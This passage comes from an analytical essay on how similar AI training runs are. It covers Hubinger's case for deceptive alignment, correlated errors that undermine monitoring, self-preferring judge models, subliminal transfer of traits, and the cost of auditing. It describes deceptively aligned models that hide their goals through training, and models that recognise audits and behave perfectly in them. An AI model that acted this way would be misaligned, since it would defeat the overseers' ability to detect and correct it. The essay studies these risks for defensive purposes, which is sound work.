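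A developer who gives up capability for similar runs might therefore make mid-training checks less reliable. But in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger allowed for a case in which similar runs converge and early training also predicts where they will end up. Persistence can also be harmful, since a bad goal learned early would last as well as a good one.

If path dependence is a design choice, as Kirk suggests, developers could allow more of it in some stages of training than in others. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected most safety-relevant path dependence to arise where a model's behaviour affects its own training data, as it does in reinforcement learning. If so, a developer willing to give up only a little capability for similar runs should probably do so in those stages.

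### Deceptive models can agree too

Hubinger's talk explains how models from different runs might all behave well in training and still be dangerous. A *deceptively aligned* model has a goal of its own and behaves well because this helps it get through training with that goal intact. In training, it behaves the same as a model that shares the developer's aims.

Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough to require a full understanding of what the developer wants. Three kinds of model could then do equally well:

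- An internally aligned model has the developer's aims built into it.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developer wants and do it.
- A deceptively aligned model wants something else and does what the developer wants for now.

If path dependence is high, the result depends on which kind of model is easiest to reach. Early in training, a model picks up rough goals, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always on the right. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect these goals before it learned about its own training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because each refinement of a goal improves performance less than the one before, while learning about the world keeps improving it. Corrigible alignment requires an exact pointer to what the developer wants, which is also hard to get right. For example, a duckling can find its mother by following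 the first thing it sees, but this simple pointer fails if it sees a person first. Hubinger argues that one simple change, making the rough goal long-term, is enough for deception, because the model then has a reason to do whatever training rewards.

If path dependence is low, every run reaches the kind of solution that training favours, and Hubinger considers two likely biases. A bias towards simplicity makes deceptive models more likely, because they can have any simple long-term goal, while an aligned model has to store a complicated one. A bias towards speed makes deceptive models less likely, because they have to reason from their own goal to good behaviour. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more, since models that do the least computation tend to generalise badly. He leans slightly towards low path dependence, but concludes that deception is the likely result whether path dependence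 is low or high.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* questions whether training could make the change that Hubinger describes. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to improve the reward. Making a model care about coins slightly further into the future may bring no extra reward, so nothing would push training that way. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection to the idea that training creates long-term goals because they lead to good behaviour, but can't rule out a gradual route. The objection is weaker if a long-term goal arises for some other reason and only later gives the model a motive to deceive.

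Kirk objected that long-term goals require the ability to plan far ahead, which a model may not yet have. Kirk also doubted that deceptive models are simpler, because they also need to represent the developer's aims, but accepted this claim after talking to Hubinger. A deceptive model can work out those aims each time it runs, so it doesn't have to store them.

People sometimes make the simplicity argument by counting, saying that far more goals lead to deception than to alignment. Counting alone is a poor guide, because trained networks usually generalise even though the vast majority of functions that fit the training data fail on new data. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* replies that Hubinger and others never meant to count functions. In his talk, Hubinger compares how much information it takes to specify each kind of algorithm.

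Hubinger's conclusion may be wrong, but an auditor can't dismiss it by pointing to agreement between runs. Suppose a training recipe has a 10% chance of always producing deceptive models that pass every test, and a 90% chance of always producing safe ones. Fifty passing runs are equally likely in both cases, so the chance of deception is still 10%. To lower it, the auditor needs a test that deceptive models would sometimes fail. Hubinger expects that fake opportunities to misbehave will expose some early deceptive models, but warns that retraining these models may only make them more careful.

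### Models that fail together

Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a problem when people rely on one model to catch another's errors. If a model and its monitor each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% get past when both miss the same attacks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture.

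A majority vote may not help when models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Similarity also affects how models grade each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a version of kappa that adjusts for the models' accuracy. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree by chance on about 65% of them (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they agree on 90%, their score is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

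All nine judge models that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, and the stronger models improved more when their mistakes differed more from the weaker models'. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

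They caution that they have not shown that similarity causes these effects, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. A researcher could test this with runs of one recipe that use different seeds, by using several runs as judges, choosing pairs that share different amounts of training, and seeing whether the bias grows with the amount shared.

When many organisations use similar models, the same people can be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. With a randomly chosen language model at each firm, the figure was about 20%. If all the firms had used the same ranking, it would have been 75%. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may be unsuitable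 for the job, but similar models also make an unfair rejection more likely to be repeated at every firm.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing models trained with different recipes. Models trained with the same recipe share an architecture and data, so their mistakes probably overlap more. A developer who gives up capability to make them more alike would increase the overlap further.

### Traits that pass between related models

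Starting every run from the same pretrained model is an easy way to make runs alike, but it may also help unwanted traits spread. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. The student acquired the preference, but generally only if both had started from the same model.

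A short calculation shows why a shared start would matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small amount d, and J describes how the model's outputs on the number data respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. With squared error as the loss, one step of gradient descent changes the student's weights in proportion to Jᵀ·J·d. The component of this change along d is proportional to

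dᵀ·Jᵀ·J·d = ‖J·d‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any data therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. A student with other starting weights differs from the teacher in many more ways, so there is no such guarantee.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is necessary, because the student needs the same internal structures that link the preference to the numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start makes a large difference but isn't strictly necessary. They trained many students from versions of Pythia-160M and counted those that developed a stronger preference than every control student. For those students, the last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

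| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

For this purpose, two fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model belong in the top row. Tang and colleagues also found that the public PolyPythias models meant to differ only in their initial weights had not used different ones, so they trained replacements. Earlier results that relied on the public versions to isolate the effect of initial weights are worth checking.

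Other experiments show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on another Qwen model's numbers named the cat, the teacher's favourite animal, in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same numbers did so in a few percent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can pass between models in the same way. A student with the same base model as its teacher reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, a gain of 32.5 percentage points. A student with a different base model stayed at about 9%, although direct training on the task raised it to 80.9%.

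*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the gap to model-specific parts of the teacher's steering direction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the whole effect is fragile and disappears when training changes all the weights, but Tang and colleagues observed the effect under those conditions too.

Different starting weights don't always keep a student from picking up its teacher's traits. Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Preferences also passed between different models, and sharing starting weights didn't consistently strengthen the transfer. A developer who uses one run to train the next should therefore audit the teacher for unwanted traits, whether or not the two runs share starting weights.

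### What differences between runs offer

When two runs disagree about an input, at least one of them is usually wrong, so a developer can use disagreement to decide which answers people should check. Suppose runs A and B are each wrong on 10% of questions. B is also wrong on half of the questions A gets wrong, and in 60% of those cases it gives the same wrong answer. Disagreement exposes 70% of A's mistakes, and people have to check 12% of the questions. If the runs were identical, disagreement would expose none of the mistakes. The developer has to run both models, but could do so only on a sample of requests or on the most dangerous topics.

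Variation between runs also lets the developer choose among them. Suppose 20 runs have harmful-answer rates that average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer tests each on 100 prompts and releases the one with the lowest measured rate. If the true rates and measurement errors are normally distributed, the chosen run's measured rate will average about 8%, but its true rate will average about 13%, because the lowest score is partly luck. That is still better than the 20% average, and testing the chosen run on new prompts would correct the estimate.

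Fresh prompts won't help if a run does well because it recognises the test. Suppose each run has a 2% chance of producing a model that recognises audits and behaves perfectly in them. Releasing the best scorer of 20 runs instead of a random run raises the chance of releasing such a model from 2% to 33% (1 − 0.98^20), because any such model among the 20 would get the top score.

Kirk makes a similar point about interpretability tools. Using a tool only to choose among finished models is less likely to produce a model that fools it than training against the tool is. But a developer who keeps training and rejecting models until one passes may still end up with a model that fools the tool. Reserving one audit method for the chosen run would give a more independent check.

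### A decision with invented numbers

Consider two hypothetical recipes. Each run of the varied recipe has an independent 10% chance of a certain fault. The uniform recipe has a 10% chance of producing the fault in every run and a 90% chance of never producing it. Before any audit, a run of either recipe has a 10% chance of being faulty. After an audit of run A that makes no mistakes, the chance that run B is faulty is as follows.

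| Result for run A | Varied recipe | Uniform recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% | 0% |
| Faulty | 10% | 100% |

Auditing A can't show which kind of recipe the developer has, because A has a 90% chance of being clean in both cases. If the two kinds seem equally likely beforehand, a clean result for A lowers B's risk only to 5%. Even after ten clean runs, the probability that the recipe is uniform is only 72%. The developer therefore needs other evidence that runs either all have this particular fault or all lack it before relying on A's result.

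Now suppose the developer knows which recipe they have and plans ten releases. An audit costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of finding the fault in a faulty run. Runs of the uniform recipe are so alike that if an audit misses the fault in one, audits would miss it in all of them. Releasing a faulty model costs $20 million. The developer withholds any model that fails its audit, and abandons the uniform recipe if one of its runs fails. The table gives the expected total cost of audits and faulty releases.

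| Plan | Varied recipe | Uniform recipe |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Audit only the first release | $19.4 million | $5.0 million |
| Audit every release | $14.0 million | $13.3 million |

The developer should audit every release made with the varied recipe, since each audit costs $1 million and prevents an expected $1.6 million of harm (0.1 × 0.8 × $20 million). One audit is enough for the uniform recipe, because later ones would find nothing new.

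Uniformity therefore saves the developer nine audits, or $9 million. If making the runs alike costs more than that in compute and lost capability, the developer should keep the varied recipe and audit every release directly. Uniformity saves nothing for a developer who plans only one release.

The $9 million advantage also depends on how alike the runs are. If each of the nine unaudited releases had its own 5% chance of a fault that the first one lacked, expected harm would rise by $9 million, cancelling the advantage.

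Both of the best plans average 0.2 faulty releases, but the uniform recipe has a 2% chance of making all ten releases faulty at once, which is practically impossible with the varied recipe and separate audits. The table lists the cost of ten faulty releases as $200 million. If ten at once would cost more than $650 million, perhaps because the models monitor one another or no sound model is left to replace them, the varied recipe is the better choice even if the uniform recipe gives up no capability.
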